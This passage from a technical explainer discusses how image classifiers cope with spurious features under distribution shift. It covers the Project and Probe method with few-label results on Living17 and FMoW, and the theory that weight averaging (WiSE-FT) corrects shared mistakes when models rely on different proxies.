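Here g is the best direction for the target data, g_d is the part of it that the d directions can express, M is the number of target labels, B is an upper bound on the loss and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The first term is the error from directions the method left out, which more labels cannot reduce. The second term is the error from fitting the weights with few labels. The number of labels must grow in proportion to d to keep the √(d/M) part of this term constant, whereas the number needed to select a single head grows only with the logarithm of the number of heads.

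The choice of directions therefore matters. A random set of 64 directions out of 1,024 captures only a quarter of the length of a typical target direction, which gives an error of about 42% by the angle formula for linear classifiers. Directions that predict the source labels do better if the target rule still uses them.

The table gives accuracy on two larger datasets, Living17 (animal photographs) and FMoW (satellite images), with very few target labels per class.

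| Method | Living17, 1 label | Living17, 2 labels | Living17, 5 labels | FMoW, 1 label | FMoW, 2 labels | FMoW, 5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 85.7% | 92.7% | 99.2% | 16.3% | 23.6% | 33.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 87.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% | 17.5% | 24.0% | 35.1% |
| Project and Probe | 91.2% | 95.7% | 99.2% | 20.2% | 28.7% | 37.2% |

Project and Probe was ahead or tied throughout, but its advantage on Living17 had disappeared once there were five labels. It was also best or tied for best on Waterbirds, CelebA, the four-image collages and Camelyon17 with any number of labels from 2 to 128 per class. Chen and colleagues trained a probe on features from the gradient method of Teney and colleagues, but it stayed inaccurate on the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR tiles even with many labels.

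The best number of directions depended on the target data. One was enough when the proxy still matched the label, but conflict cases and the hardest collage tiles required many more. Chen and colleagues chose the number using a separate set of labelled target examples, so the method used more labels than the table shows. They leave open how to choose the number without those extra labels.

### Averages that correct shared mistakes

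Averaging the heads requires no target labels, and the average can be right where every head is wrong. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect in WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a pretrained image model with those of a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet. On five shifted versions of ImageNet, the pretrained model averaged 58.1% accuracy, the fine-tuned one 53.8% and the combination 63.0%. A substantial part of the gain came from images that both models had misclassified. Both models were right and the combination wrong on only about 0.5% of images.

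Their explanation is that the two models give different wrong answers because they rely on different proxies. Suppose one model uses an animal's shape and background, and the other uses its shape and fur. For a brown dog on grass, the first gives scores of 0.4 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 0 for camel, because the cows in the training data stood on grass. The second gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6, because the camels were brown. Both are wrong, but averaging their scores gives 0.4 for dog and 0.3 each for cow and camel, so the combined answer is "dog".

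Averaging the scores of two wrong models can give the right label only if there are at least three classes. With two classes, both models favour the same wrong label, so the average favours it too.

The theory of Lin and colleagues treats each feature as a vote. In their main example, each model has two intended features, which always vote for the right class, and three proxies. On new data, each proxy independently takes a random value with probability p, so it votes for any particular wrong class with probability p/3. A model errs outright if all three proxies vote for the same wrong class. If two vote for one wrong class and the third for the other, there is a tie, which it loses half the time. The total error is

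2(p/3)³ + ½ × 6(p/3)³ = 5p³/27,

or 13.5% at p = 0.9. The average of two models with no features in common has four intended features and six proxies, and the same calculation gives

2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729,

or 2.7%. In simulations, the accuracies were 86.6% and 97.4%, which match these values. (The published proposition gives p³/9 for the single model, which seems to omit the outright errors.)

The theory assumes unlimited data, little noise, and features that are orthogonal and equally strong. It also requires both models to have learned enough of the intended features. At p = 0.9, averaging a model that has 5 intended features and 20 proxies with one that has 20 other proxies and no intended features gives worse results than using the first model alone. The models' scores must also be on a similar scale. The fine-tuned model in WiSE-FT was overconfident, and correcting this raised the combination's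 accuracy from 63.0% to 64.9%.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, averaging networks helped with many proxies but not with one. Each image contained 32 coloured patches, all of which matched the digit in training. At p = 0.8, one network scored 49.3% and the average of 16 networks scored 64.9%. When all 32 patches showed the same colour, leaving only one proxy, one network scored 27.9% and the average of 16 scored 27.8%.

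Averaging over many proxies is therefore different from containing the intended rule. The average works when proxies fail independently, because their wrong votes are spread across different answers. If they fail together, as when every background, coat and sky in a new region points to the same wrong animal, the average fails too, but the intended rule is still right. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such averages can fail in the worst case, and their theory concerns expected accuracy instead.
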